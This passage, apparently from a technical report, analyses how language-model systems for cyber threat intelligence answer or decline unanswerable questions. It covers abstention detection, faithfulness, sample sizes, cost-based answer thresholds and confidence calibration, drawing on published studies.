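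Sinha and McDonald then added worked examples to the prompt. To explain why F1 changed, they split each change into an extraction part and an answerability part. The extraction part covers answerable questions that the model answered both with and without the examples, and the answerability part covers all other questions. For each part, they added up the changes in score and divided by 614. If a model copies a better passage and its score on a question rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the extraction part gains 0.2/614. If the model declines a question on which it had previously scored 0.7, the answerability part loses 0.7/614.

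Two examples of answerable questions raised the average F1 from 0.692 to 0.706. Answerability accounted for 64% of the gain when measured by word overlap, but extraction accounted for 73% when measured by comparing the medical entities in the two passages. Sinha and McDonald therefore don't claim that such examples work mainly through either answerability or extraction.

The third example was an unanswerable near miss. Its question was about stones in the gallbladder, but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Adding the example lowered the average F1 by 0.0126. The answerability part was −0.0127 and the extraction part was +0.0001, so the example changed which questions the models answered but had almost no effect on the quality of their answers. The average false-answer rate fell from 17.1% to 14.3%, while the average over-abstention rate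 rose from 10.5% to 14.2%.

Across all the models, the example removed 73 false answers and introduced 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55. It also made the models decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. About three-quarters of those withdrawn answers had scored at least 0.5, so the models lost nearly four reasonably good answers for each false answer avoided, net of the new ones. The withdrawn answers had scored about as well as the ones the models kept (0.70 against 0.75 on average, a difference that could be chance). The models seem to have started declining more questions in general, without getting much better at picking out the ones they should decline.

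LLaMA 4 Scout alone accounts for 34 of the 55. Its false-answer rate was 26.0% with no examples, 40.3% with one answerable example and 12.3% once the prompt included the unanswerable example. The rate fell in only 7 of the 13 models. A team that edits its assistant's prompt should therefore measure both rates again. The experiment used only one unanswerable example and always placed it third, so another example might have a different effect.

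Sinha and McDonald also tried a consensus gate, which replaces a model's answer with an abstention unless enough of the other 12 models answer the question too. They chose the required number on half of the reports, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Without examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 percentage points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point, a much better trade-off than with the unanswerable example. F1 did not detectably change.

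The gate helped most where false answers were common, lowering DeepSeek V3.2's false-answer rate by 14.4 points. Once the prompt included the unanswerable example, the average reduction shrank to 1.1 points. A smaller gate with a single partner model typically lowered the false-answer rate by 4.9 points but also lowered F1 by 0.013. The full version needs 13 model calls for every question. Sinha and McDonald present it as evidence that the decision to answer can be improved separately, rather than as a product design.

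The physicians' labels in this study contain some errors, and no radiologist judged whether a false answer would have harmed a patient. Each model also received the right report. An assistant that searches hundreds of threat reports can fail to find the right one, so its rates could be quite different.

### Deciding whether a response is an abstention

All these counts assume that somebody can tell an abstention from an answer. With thousands of responses, software usually does the sorting.

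The simplest program for detecting abstentions looks for phrases such as "I don't know" or "the report does not say". *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) used a phrase list that covered more than 95% of the outputs and a language model to sort the rest. However, a response can contain both an abstention phrase and an unsupported answer, as in "The report does not say how Slate Heron got in, but it was probably a flaw in the remote-access software". If a tester counts this response as an abstention, the system's measured false-answer rate will be too low.

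Testers can instead ask the system to flag unanswerable questions explicitly. Saadat and colleagues told their models to return the number 5 if a question had no answer, after early trials in which models often noted the problem in their explanations but still gave a confident answer. Flags are easy to count, but how often a model returns one can depend heavily on the format of the question. LLaVA returned a 5 for at least 95% of the unanswerable questions when it answered freely, but for at most 4% when the prompt also listed four possible answers.

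A response's flag can also disagree with its text. Sinha and McDonald used the flag, so they counted a response marked "answerable" as an answer even if it contained no passage. That suits a program that reads only the flag, but a test of an assistant for people has to check the text as well, because an analyst reads the text.

A judge model can handle wording that a phrase list would miss, but it also makes mistakes. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge agreed with a human check on 89% of 200 responses. It sometimes mistook direct answers for abstentions, and it missed some abstentions that simply denied a false premise. These errors largely cancelled out, so the judge found abstentions in 44% of the responses and the human check in 46%. They may not cancel out in a comparison of two systems if one hedges more than the other.

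The judge for *AgentAbstain* did better, disagreeing with most of the human raters in 4 of 200 cases. In all four, it counted a response as an abstention when they did not. The researchers had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds, for instance to recognise an agent that blocks the risky step but finishes the safe ones.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) detects abstentions with a phrase list and a judge, which together agreed with people on 84 of 100 responses. The detector found 43 abstentions where people found 33, mostly because it gave too much weight to hedging in responses that went on to give a definite answer. Of the 67 responses that people considered answers, it counted 13 as abstentions. If it made that mistake equally often elsewhere, a system that answered every unanswerable question would appear to answer only 81% of them.

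The judge's instructions can also bias its verdicts. Li and Gu reprint the prompt for the AbstentionBench judge, which includes the correct label for whether the model should abstain. A judge given this label may count an ambiguous response to an unanswerable question as an abstention. Testers can avoid this risk by showing the judge only the question and the response. They should also check a sample of verdicts by hand for each system, since systems word their abstentions differently.

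### Why faithfulness is a different measure

Many tests of RAG systems report faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved passages support the claims in a response. It sounds like the false-answer rate in reverse, but the two can diverge. Suppose the analyst asks which vulnerability Slate Heron exploited at Harrow Freight and the assistant replies:

> In March 2026 Slate Heron broke into Harrow Freight, a shipping company, through a flaw in the company's remote-access software and installed Tindrop, a loader.

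The first sentence contains perhaps four claims, and the report supports all of them. The second contains one, which the assistant made up. A score that averages over claims would be 80%, although the only claim that answers the question is false. A longer introduction would raise the score further.

A response can also be completely faithful and still useless, like the answer "Slate Heron used malware". If the analyst asks when staff removed Tindrop and the assistant replies "I cannot answer that", the reply makes no unsupported claim about the attack, so it may not lower a faithfulness score, but it does raise the over-abstention rate. If the analyst asks about Slate Heron and the assistant accurately repeats a retrieved passage about a different group, the response is faithful to its source but doesn't answer the question.

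Faithfulness helps find invented details in long answers, but it can't replace a count of the unanswerable questions that the system answered. Hamzić and colleagues report both measures for their threat-report systems.

### How much fifty questions can show

Suppose a system correctly declines 38 of 50 unanswerable questions, or 76%. Another 50 questions of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 63% to 86%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate. The false-answer rate is 24%, with a range of about 14% to 37%. Fifty is a realistic number, since Hamzić and colleagues asked each model 50 unanswerable questions.

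A system that gives no false answers to 50 unanswerable questions could still have a true false-answer rate of up to about 7%. The example of systems A and B had only 20 unanswerable questions, so A's true rate could be roughly 30% to 70%, given its measured rate of 50%, and B's could be 5% to 36%, given its measured rate of 15%. To measure a rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, a tester needs about 385 unanswerable questions. Adding answerable questions to the test doesn't make the estimate more precise.

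These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but several questions often concern the same report. If a model misreads the Slate Heron report, it may give false answers to all the questions about it. Sinha and McDonald drew their 154 unanswerable questions from 57 reports, so they calculated their ranges by resampling whole reports. This gives a range of 17.7% to 35.3% for DeepSeek V3.2's false-answer rate of 26.0%. Treating the questions as independent would give a narrower range, about 20% to 33%.

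When two systems answer the same questions, comparing them question by question can detect smaller differences than comparing two separate ranges. Sinha and McDonald compared models this way and accounted for the grouping of questions by report. Only three of the other 12 models had a clearly higher false-answer rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average rates and their spread across three responses to every question. The spread shows how much the results vary because the model words its responses differently each time. It doesn't show how the model would do on other questions, so three runs of 50 questions are not equivalent to 150 different questions.

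Adding more questions also doesn't correct wrong labels or a lenient judge. If 7% of the "unanswerable" questions have answers, a test with 5,000 of them will give a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong rate.

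## How often do threat-intelligence systems answer unanswerable questions?

Hamzić and colleagues seem to have run the only published test that put unanswerable questions to systems that answer from threat reports. They compared four designs. The best abstained on 76% of these questions, which gives a false-answer rate of 24%. The figures for the other three conflict, and two of those designs could have a false-answer rate of either a few percent or 100%.

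### Turning reports into a graph

Three of the four designs answer from a knowledge graph, so the researchers first had to build one. For each test run, they randomly drew 15 reports from a public collection of 150. The language model GPT-5.2 read each report and wrote commands in Cypher, a language for filling and querying graph databases. The researchers instructed it to use only 17 types of entity, such as threat actor, malware, victim and date, and 20 types of relation, such as "uses", "attacked" and "exploits".

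From the Slate Heron report, a model following these instructions would probably record a group, a piece of malware and two victims, and link the group to the other three. It would have trouble recording that staff removed Tindrop on 17 March or that the authors saw no ransomware, because none of the 20 relations can express either fact. Each entity also has a free-text summary, which may or may not include such details.

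The graphs were sparse, averaging 1.6 relations per report by one of the paper's figures and 2.9 by another. All 63 CVE numbers in the reports appeared in the graphs, but the researchers couldn't check whether all the groups and malware did too, because their names have no fixed format to search for.

### Four ways to search

Plain RAG gives the model the three closest 200-character passages from the original text, or roughly 90 words. The reports averaged only 137 words, so a run of 15 came to about 2,000 words, which any of the models could have read in full. The researchers explain the limit by saying that a model can't take in a whole database, which is true of a real collection but didn't apply here.

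The graph system has the model write a database query. After a filter has rejected questions that have nothing to do with cyber threats, the model receives the question, the permitted entities and relations, and three similar questions with their queries. For "Which vulnerability did Slate Heron exploit?" it might write:

```
MATCH (g:ThreatActor {name: "Slate Heron"})-[:exploits]->(v:CVE)
RETURN v.name
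```

If the query is faulty or returns nothing, the software sends it back to the model for repair, up to 25 times. Once a query returns something, the model turns the result into a sentence. The query above correctly returns nothing, because the report names no vulnerability, but the software would still send it back for repair.

The critique system starts from the graph system's query and result. It then uses a separate prompt to have the model look for faults in the query and rewrite it if necessary, up to six times, though one rewrite was usually enough.

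The hybrid system runs a graph query and, in parallel, searches a set of short texts by keyword and by meaning. A final prompt merges the results and gives priority to the graph for exact facts. The short texts are descriptions of the graph's own entities and relations, although the paper presents the system as a combination of graph and text. Neither search covers the original reports, so neither can find a detail that GPT-5.2 left out of the graph.

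### The questions and the judge

Each run had 66 questions:

| Type | Questions per run | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 15 | Look up one fact about one entity |
| Single-hop | 15 | Follow one relation |
| Multi-hop | 15 | Follow several relations, or count |
| Guided | 16 | Explain something an analyst might ask, on themes from an Australian government report |
| Unanswerable | 5 | Recognise that the information is missing |

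The researchers ran five models ten times each: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-mini, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Small and Mixtral 8x7B. Across all runs, the models received 3,300 questions, 250 of them unanswerable. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

A language model wrote the questions. For every type except the guided ones, it worked from the Cypher commands instead of the reports. One unanswerable question asked for a vulnerability's severity score, and another asked which version of the file-transfer program GoAnywhere a vulnerability affected. Both seem close to answerable, since the vulnerabilities are in the collection.

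The researchers checked how varied the questions were, how long the reference answers were, and that the reports contained answers to the guided questions. They don't describe checking that the reports lacked answers to the unanswerable ones. In the case of the GoAnywhere question, the graph had no field for software versions, but reports about vulnerabilities often state them. If this report did, plain RAG could have found the right version and still been marked as giving a false answer.

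A judge model compared every reply with a reference answer and gave it four scores from 0 to 5. The total, out of 50, is

4 × agreement + 3 × adequacy + 2 × faithfulness + clarity.

When a question has no answer according to the reference, a reply that clearly acknowledges this without speculating gets full marks for agreement, adequacy and faithfulness, and so scores at least 45. To validate the rubric, the researchers compared the judge's four scores with one another, but they report no comparison with human graders. Agreement and faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.92, so "faithfulness" here mostly measures whether a reply matched the reference.

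### Two measures that disagree

The researchers also sorted the replies to unanswerable questions into abstentions and attempted answers. The table shows those results beside the judge's verdicts on the same type of question. A reply is unfaithful if its faithfulness score is 2 or less.

| Design | Abstained | Unfaithful | Scored 15 or less out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 0% | 10% | 6% |
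| Graph | 44% | 46% | 46% |
| Critique | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Hybrid | 76% | 20% | 20% |

The hybrid system answered 24% of the questions, and the judge found 20% of its replies unfaithful, so its two figures are consistent. The critique system's two figures can't both be right. If it confidently answered every unanswerable question, a judge following the rubric should have marked nearly all of its replies unfaithful, but the judge marked only 4%.

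Plain RAG has the same problem. Hamzić and colleagues suggest that its answers, though overconfident, "tend to align superficially with plausible refusals". A simpler explanation is that many of them were abstentions misclassified as answers. In the paper's example, the hybrid system abstained with the words "I don't know". A search for that phrase would miss "The context does not mention a severity score". It would also miss "No severity score is recorded", which a model might well write after an empty database result. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers told abstentions from answers.

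Plain RAG's results on the other questions support the guess. The judge marked 55% of its replies to simple questions unfaithful, although those questions had answers. A system that invents an answer whenever its three passages fall short should do badly on both simple and unanswerable questions. One that often abstains should do well on unanswerable questions but badly on simple ones, where an abstention doesn't match the reference answer. Some of the "hallucinations" counted in 46% of plain RAG's replies may therefore be needless abstentions.

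Plain RAG invented some answers. Asked for the severity score of CVE-2024-21338, it replied "9.1", although the reference answer was that the reports didn't contain the score. This one example doesn't show how often it invented answers.

Which design looks safest depends on the measure. The hybrid system abstained most often, but the critique system ranked first on the judge's scores and the hybrid ranked third. The order is similar when the judge's scores are averaged across all five models. On unanswerable questions, the hybrid system scored 4.8 points lower than plain RAG and the graph system 11.8 points lower. The critique system scored 1.2 points higher than plain RAG, which could be chance. A person could settle the matter in an afternoon by reading the 100 or so disputed replies from plain RAG and the critique system.

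The paper gives no over-abstention rate for any design, but the hybrid system's was probably low. Only about 6% of its replies to answerable questions scored 15 or less, which is roughly the most a needless abstention could score if it got no points for agreement or adequacy. For plain RAG the share was about 40%, so it could have declined a large share of the questions that the reports did answer.

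### Fifty questions, probably from one model

The percentages in the table appear to rest on 50 unanswerable questions, not 250. The analysis of failures covers 660 questions, which is ten runs with a single model. With 50 questions, the hybrid system's 76% would be 38 out of 50, and its false-answer rate could be from 14% to 37% given sampling error alone.

The researchers don't name the model, but it is almost certainly GPT-5.2. The graph system averaged about 110 seconds per question in the failure analysis. Over the whole test, it averaged 128 seconds with GPT-5.2 and only 39 seconds with Kimi K2 Thinking, the next slowest model.

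If the model is GPT-5.2, two of the paper's results contradict each other. In one table, all 50 of the graph system's replies to unanswerable questions scored 10 or less, but in the failure analysis, only 46% scored 15 or less.

The first of those results is also hard to reconcile with a 44% abstention rate, because a clear abstention scores at least 45. Blank replies might explain this mismatch. The graph system often returned nothing after a long series of failed queries, and the researchers call one such case a "partial success". If they counted blank replies as abstentions but the judge gave them almost no marks, the system could have both a 44% abstention rate and 50 very low scores, though this would not explain the 46%.

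Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The table with the 50 failures lists 66 failures among GPT-5.2's 660 questions, or 10%, but elsewhere the paper gives the rate as 27%. Adding the critique step raised the graph system's average score by 9.3 points in one set of results and 2.5 in another, although both sets cover all five models. Perhaps the paper mixes results from different versions of the experiment.

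Searching only a graph and retrying until something turns up is a poor way to handle unanswerable questions, whether the graph system gave a bad reply to 46%, 56% or 100% of them.

The guided questions gave a similar result. The reports contained the answers, but the graph often lacked the concepts the questions mentioned, so many were effectively unanswerable for the graph system. The judge marked 84% of its replies to these questions unfaithful, compared with 42% for plain RAG and 16% for the hybrid. The researchers call this "structural hallucination", meaning an answer that fits the result of the graph query but not the report. Some of the 84% may again be needless abstentions.

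### Thirty-nine minutes without an answer

With GPT-5.2, the graph system spent an average of 520 seconds on an unanswerable question. The GoAnywhere question took the longest, at 2,348 seconds. The model queried the database for a property called "affected_version", which didn't exist. It then tried "version", "vulnerable_version", "product_version" and other names until it had used all 25 attempts, and returned a blank. Plain RAG gave a version number in 1.3 seconds, and the critique system also gave an answer. The hybrid system abstained after 18.7 seconds.

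A time limit would stop the wait, and the researchers suggest returning "insufficient information" when it expires, but that message would sometimes be false. Another question was about which vulnerability attackers exploited in an incident involving the group APT37 and Internet Explorer. The graph contained the answer, but the graph system used the wrong name for a relation and stopped after 736 seconds without finding it. An analyst who read "insufficient information" would stop looking for a CVE number that was in the database. A message saying that the search failed would be accurate for both questions.

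Slowness is also a weak sign of failure. Of the replies that took more than a minute, 56% were failures, and they accounted for 60% of all failures. Of those that took more than five minutes, 70% were failures, but they accounted for only 29% of all failures.

The critique system answered the APT37 question correctly in 4.9 seconds, which the paper presents as a large gain in speed over the graph system's 736 seconds. The critique system works from the graph system's query and result, so it can't have finished in 4.9 seconds if it had to wait for both. Either it started from an early version of the query, or the 4.9 seconds cover only the critique. A team that plans around these timings should measure them again.

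The hybrid system's extra searches add both cost and delay. With GPT-5.2, the researchers estimate that an unanswerable question costs 4.6 cents, compared with 0.8 cents for plain RAG. With GPT-4.1-mini, the figures are 0.5 and 0.1 cents. For most security teams, these amounts are trivial compared with the cost of an hour of an analyst's time. The delay might matter more to them, since the average wait per question was 47 seconds with GPT-5.2, though it was under 5 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini.

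The designs mostly failed on different questions. Always picking the better of the critique and hybrid replies would lower the failure rate to 0.9%, from 4.8% for the hybrid system alone. The researchers picked the better reply using the judge's scores, which depend on knowing the reference answer. A real assistant would have to choose without those scores, and on an unanswerable question the choice would be between a confident answer and "I don't know".

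### Is it the search or the prompt?

Each of the four designs had its own prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. The hybrid system may have abstained more often because its final prompt encouraged it to, and plain RAG might also have abstained more often with that wording.

*Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) shows how much a prompt can matter. The study used three search methods, two based on graphs and one on text passages, to write plans for hunting an attacker in a company's network. With a generic prompt, the plans for the Russian group APT28 scored 6, 24 and 23 out of 100. When the researchers kept the searches the same but added five strict rules to the prompt, including one on staying faithful to the source, the scores rose to 80, 79 and 78.

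These results come from one group and one kind of task, and the scores measure plan quality, not abstention. Even so, the prompt changed the scores by 55 to 74 points, while the three search methods ended up within 2 points of each other. To learn whether a graph helps a system abstain, researchers would have to run all four designs above with the same instructions about missing information.

### What other threat-intelligence tests measure

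Most tests of language models in this field can't produce a false-answer rate, because every question has an answer. Sleeba and Nath describe several of the best known. CTIBench tests whether a model can match a vulnerability to its underlying weakness, predict its severity, extract attack techniques from reports and name the attacker. AthenaBench adds fresh data from live sources and a task on recommending defences. SEvenLLM uses questions and answers that GPT-4 generated from security companies' reports and news. In all of these, a model gets no credit for replying "the report does not say".

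The test in *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) favours going beyond the text. It has 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 threat reports. Each question has up to six options, and a model must select all the right ones and no others. The tested models got 43% to 53% of the questions right when they read the reports as images, and 5 to 10 percentage points more when they read extracted text. Random guessing would score about 2%.

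Every question has at least one right option, so abstaining is always wrong. For one large set of questions, the question-writing model was also instructed to make sure that "the correct answer is not explicitly stated in the report", and a checking model was prompted to reject any question that the report answered directly. This makes sense for a test of inference, but a developer who tuned a model to do well on it would be rewarding answers that go beyond the text, and the test has no questions where doing so is a mistake. A model could score highly by recognising ransomware from its behaviour and still name a sponsor for Slate Heron.

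*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how a RAG system works. Its 1,860 questions cover nine tasks, and the models can search vulnerability databases, attack catalogues and 321 threat reports. Some questions require combining reports that call the same attacker by different names. For these questions, the search often ranked reports about other attackers above the right ones. A missed report can make an answerable question look unanswerable, so the test measures one cause of false answers. It doesn't measure the false answers themselves, because none of the nine tasks consists of unanswerable questions.

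The test by Chen and colleagues that follows analysts' real work does let models reject an article. In the first stage, a model decides whether the article contains enough usable information to investigate, for example to identify the attacker or the cause. Experts had already made that decision for 488 articles. The models rarely rejected an article that the experts had accepted, but the experts had accepted at most 40% of the articles that the models accepted.

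The experts accepted 99 of the 488 articles and rejected 389. If the test used all 488, the published percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 175 of the 389 rejected articles (45%) when it saw a short description and 227 (58%) when it saw the full text. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini accepted 35% and 39%, respectively. Both models accepted more of the rejected articles when they saw the full text, perhaps because a longer text contains more that looks useful. Both models are now old, and these rates don't measure how often they give false answers, since an article can be unsuitable for reasons other than missing facts.

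Some newer systems can report that they found nothing, but their developers don't say how well this works. *LODESTONE* (2026) links records of activity on a computer to descriptions of attacks in threat reports and writes up the investigation. If its search finds no matching report, it records that. The evaluation covers the quality of the write-ups, the search and two steps in between. It doesn't separately measure how often the system finds a "match" for an attack that no report describes, which would be the equivalent of answering an unanswerable question.

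Grading rules can also penalize abstention. *Minerva* (2026) trains language models for threat intelligence and includes a prompt for a judge model that labels responses good or bad. Under this prompt, a response is bad if it invents details, such as a CVE number or a malware name, or if it refuses to answer, even when the evidence can't answer the question. Filtering training examples with this prompt would therefore remove abstentions as well as inventions.

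### Real details in the wrong place

The rate of false answers doesn't show where their content comes from. Some may be pure invention, which seems to be more common where evidence is thin. In *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026), a language model summarized 35 malware samples from the traces they left when run in isolation. Software then checked whether each statement cited evidence. Of 437 statements, 28% cited evidence that existed, 60% cited nothing, and 12% cited evidence that did not exist.

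Most of the statements without valid citations came from the 24 samples that produced the least evidence. For the 11 samples that produced the most, 79% of the statements had a valid citation. An uncited statement may still be true, so these figures don't measure how often the model was wrong. But the model kept writing when it had little evidence, as a model does when it gives a false answer to an unanswerable question.

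Long threat reports pose a problem because they contain many real names and numbers that are irrelevant to the question. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had language models extract attackers, vulnerabilities and attack techniques from 315 reports. The models found most of the items in the answer key but added many others. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 CVE numbers per report, although the key never had more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a much stronger model, did no better.

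Qian then had two other language models sort a sample of 360 extracted items, and weighted the results to represent all of them:

| Kind of item | Share |
|---|---|
| Mentioned in the report, but only as background | 65.6% |
| Relevant to the attack, but missing from the answer key | 19.9% |
| Correct | 10.0% |
| No support in the report | 1.2% |
| Other | 3.3% |

The paper describes these as shares of the errors, but they include the 10% that were correct. Leaving those out barely changes the main result, which is that the models hardly ever made anything up. They mostly attached a real detail from the report to the wrong attack. In a similar example from Chen and colleagues, a model took the identifier of a software change from an article and presented it as the hash of a malicious file.

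Extraction isn't the same as answering a question. A model that has to list vulnerabilities will list too many, but it might be more careful if asked which one Slate Heron exploited. A language model's classification of 360 items also shouldn't carry too much weight. Still, the pattern matches results on SQuAD 2.0, where systems often picked a plausible but wrong phrase from the paragraph.

The pattern also makes searching the report for a CVE number a weaker check. If the assistant took the number from a passing remark about another group, the search would find it and seem to confirm the answer. The analyst would have to read the surrounding sentence to see that it describes the other group's attack.

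## How sure should a system be before it answers?

Suppose the assistant has a candidate answer to one of the retailer's questions, and the answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer costs the team nothing, a wrong answer costs W and an abstention costs A. If the assistant answers, the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it abstains, the cost is A, whatever p is. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p)W is less than A, which means

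p > 1 − A/W.

The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a program may decline to classify an input. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for such a program and how its error rate relates to its rejection rate. Later work writes c for the penalty for a rejection when the penalty for an error is 1, so c is A/W here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program needs to know only whether a prediction's probability is above the threshold. If c is 0.2, the program accepts predictions with probabilities of 88% and 96%, because both exceed 80%. The penalty for a rejection can also vary by input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

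### Costs in analyst minutes

The costs below are invented, but they show how far the threshold can move:

| Situation | Cost of abstaining | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team patches whatever the assistant names | 20 minutes | 600 minutes | 96.7% |
| The analyst catches a wrong answer at once | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 50% |
| Tindrop is sending data out, and the team needs its server address | 300 minutes | 600 minutes | 50% |

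In the first case, the analyst spends 20 minutes searching if the system abstains, but the team spends ten hours patching and investigating the wrong product if the system gives a wrong CVE number. In the second, the analyst notices the mistake while drafting the patch request, so the wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and the analyst still has to do the 20-minute search. In the third, more data gets out every minute that the analyst doesn't have the address.

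A wrong answer usually leaves the team without the right one, so W is A plus some extra harm H. The threshold is then H/(A + H), which is 50% whenever H equals A. This is why the second and third cases have the same threshold. The formula also matches the grading rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which a threshold of 96.7% corresponds to deducting 29 points for a wrong answer. Here, that threshold comes from an H of 580 minutes, which is 29 times the A of 20 minutes.

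High stakes alone are not enough reason for a security assistant to lean towards abstaining, because under this rule, making both harms ten times larger leaves the threshold unchanged. The threshold depends on how the extra harm of a wrong answer compares with the harm of not answering. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a wrongly locked account is no big deal. If a wrong lock adds 10 minutes of work and inaction adds 300, the threshold is 10/310, or about 3%, so the team should lock the account even on a faint suspicion. Closing an investigation requires much more confidence, because a wrong closure does a lot of extra harm and waiting another day does little.

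The threshold therefore depends on how the answer will be used, and the same question can need two thresholds. A CVE number might need 50% confidence if it goes to an analyst who reads the report, and 96.7% if it goes to a patching program. The lower figure holds only if the analyst catches every wrong answer. If the analyst catches nine in ten, the average loss from a wrong answer is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 600 = 96 minutes, and the threshold rises to 79%.

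Few teams know how much time a wrong answer wastes, but even a rough estimate helps set the threshold. If an abstention adds 20 minutes of work, the threshold is 93.3% when a wrong answer adds 300 minutes and 98.3% when it adds 1,200. Time spent checking answers also raises the threshold. When a wrong answer adds 600 minutes, spending five minutes checking every answer, right or wrong, raises the threshold from 96.7% to 97.5%.

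### What a confidence of 98% has to mean

The rule depends on an accurate value of p. For threat reports, p must be the probability that the answer is both right and supported by the reports, so it is zero for an unanswerable question. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues found a CVE number in 27.6% of reports. If an assistant named a CVE number for every report, and was right for 95% of the reports that contained one, it would be right for only 26.2% of all reports (0.95 × 27.6%).

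A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, often ten of them, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Here is an example with two bands:

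| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 39 | 78% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.10 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, which is large enough to make the system answer when it should abstain. In the first case above, answers with 98% confidence would pass the 96.7% threshold, but only 78% of them are right. Answering therefore loses an average of 0.22 × 600 = 132 minutes, compared with 20 for abstaining.

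A good confidence score has to rank right answers above wrong ones as well as have a low calibration error. If the assistant gave all 100 answers a confidence of 69%, the calibration error would be zero, because 69 of them are right, but the team couldn't use the scores to tell which answers to trust.

### Calibration on real threat reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports, averaging 3,009 words, about campaigns between 2008 and 2020. The models had to extract four kinds of item from each report. Precision is the share of extracted items that were right, and recall is the share of the right items that the model found. Earlier studies had reported precision of 83% to 89%, but on single sentences or short paragraphs. The table gives the range across the three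 models when the prompts included no worked examples.

| Item | Precision | Recall | Calibration error (GPT-4o only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% | 0.16 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% | 0.25 |
| Vulnerability | 67–72% | 87–90% | 0.28 |
| Attack route | 53–68% | 74–83% | 0.13 |

About three in ten of the CVE numbers were wrong, and GPT-4o's confidence in its CVE numbers was off by 28 percentage points on average. Mezzi and colleagues calculated that confidence from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to each piece of text it generated, which they could not do for the other two models.

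The models did much worse from memory. Given a group's name and a description, they listed at most 17% of the vulnerabilities it had exploited, and at most 21% of the ones they listed were right. They named the group's country correctly 70% to 78% of the time. An assistant that answers from memory when the report doesn't contain the answer may therefore do passably when asked for a group's country but very badly when asked for CVE numbers.

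Mezzi and colleagues also ran each task ten times with settings meant to make the output repeatable, and concluded that the models were inconsistent. But the average scores were fairly stable, with a 90% range for each model at most 2 percentage points wide for extraction and 6 for answers from memory. These ranges don't show how often the same report produced different CVE numbers in different runs. Since three in ten CVE numbers were wrong and the averages barely moved, the models may mostly have repeated their mistakes.

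The paper also concludes that worked examples and extra training helped little and sometimes hurt. Yet worked examples improved all three models' combined scores for vulnerabilities, although GPT-4o's calibration error for vulnerabilities rose to 0.35. The results after extra training are doubtful because GPT-4o and Mistral have identical published scores for every item in both tasks, which looks like a copying error.

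All three models are now old, but Qian's 2026 study tested three newer ones on the same collection. Qian asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and the calibration error was between 0.53 and 0.94. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only one that was its maker's flagship rather than a cheap model, was no better, at 0.63 to 0.94. Qian used a different kind of confidence and a stricter answer key, so these figures don't show that models have got worse since GPT-4o. The key listed only the main vulnerabilities of each campaign, so a CVE number that the report mentioned in passing counted as an error, as it would for an analyst asking what the attackers exploited.

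Studies outside threat intelligence have also found overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports that all three models it tested were systematically overconfident about whether the code they had written was secure.

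### Why confidence can be high when the report is silent

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. But the model generates that score as text, and it can be influenced by things that don't make the answer more likely to be right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four small open models general-knowledge questions with three retrieved passages each, and the average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model. In a controlled test with two of the models, adding two unhelpful passages to the one with the answer made the models more confident. When the added passages contradicted the right answer, calibration got much worse, but confidence hardly changed. A search for Slate Heron's vulnerability returns several passages about the group but none with the answer, and the amount of related text could raise the stated confidence in the same way.

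In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer they had written than in the same answer from a user. Calibration improved by up to 26% when the researchers presented the model's answer as the user's. A team can easily do the same by having the assistant rate its confidence in its draft as if the analyst had typed it, although this adds no evidence about what the report contains.

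Mezzi and colleagues used token probabilities, which come from inside the model. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. These probabilities measure how predictable the text is. Once the model starts copying a CVE number from a passage about another group, each further digit is almost certain, so the score is high even though the number belongs to a different attack. A variant is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives the word "True". Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and Qian couldn't get them.

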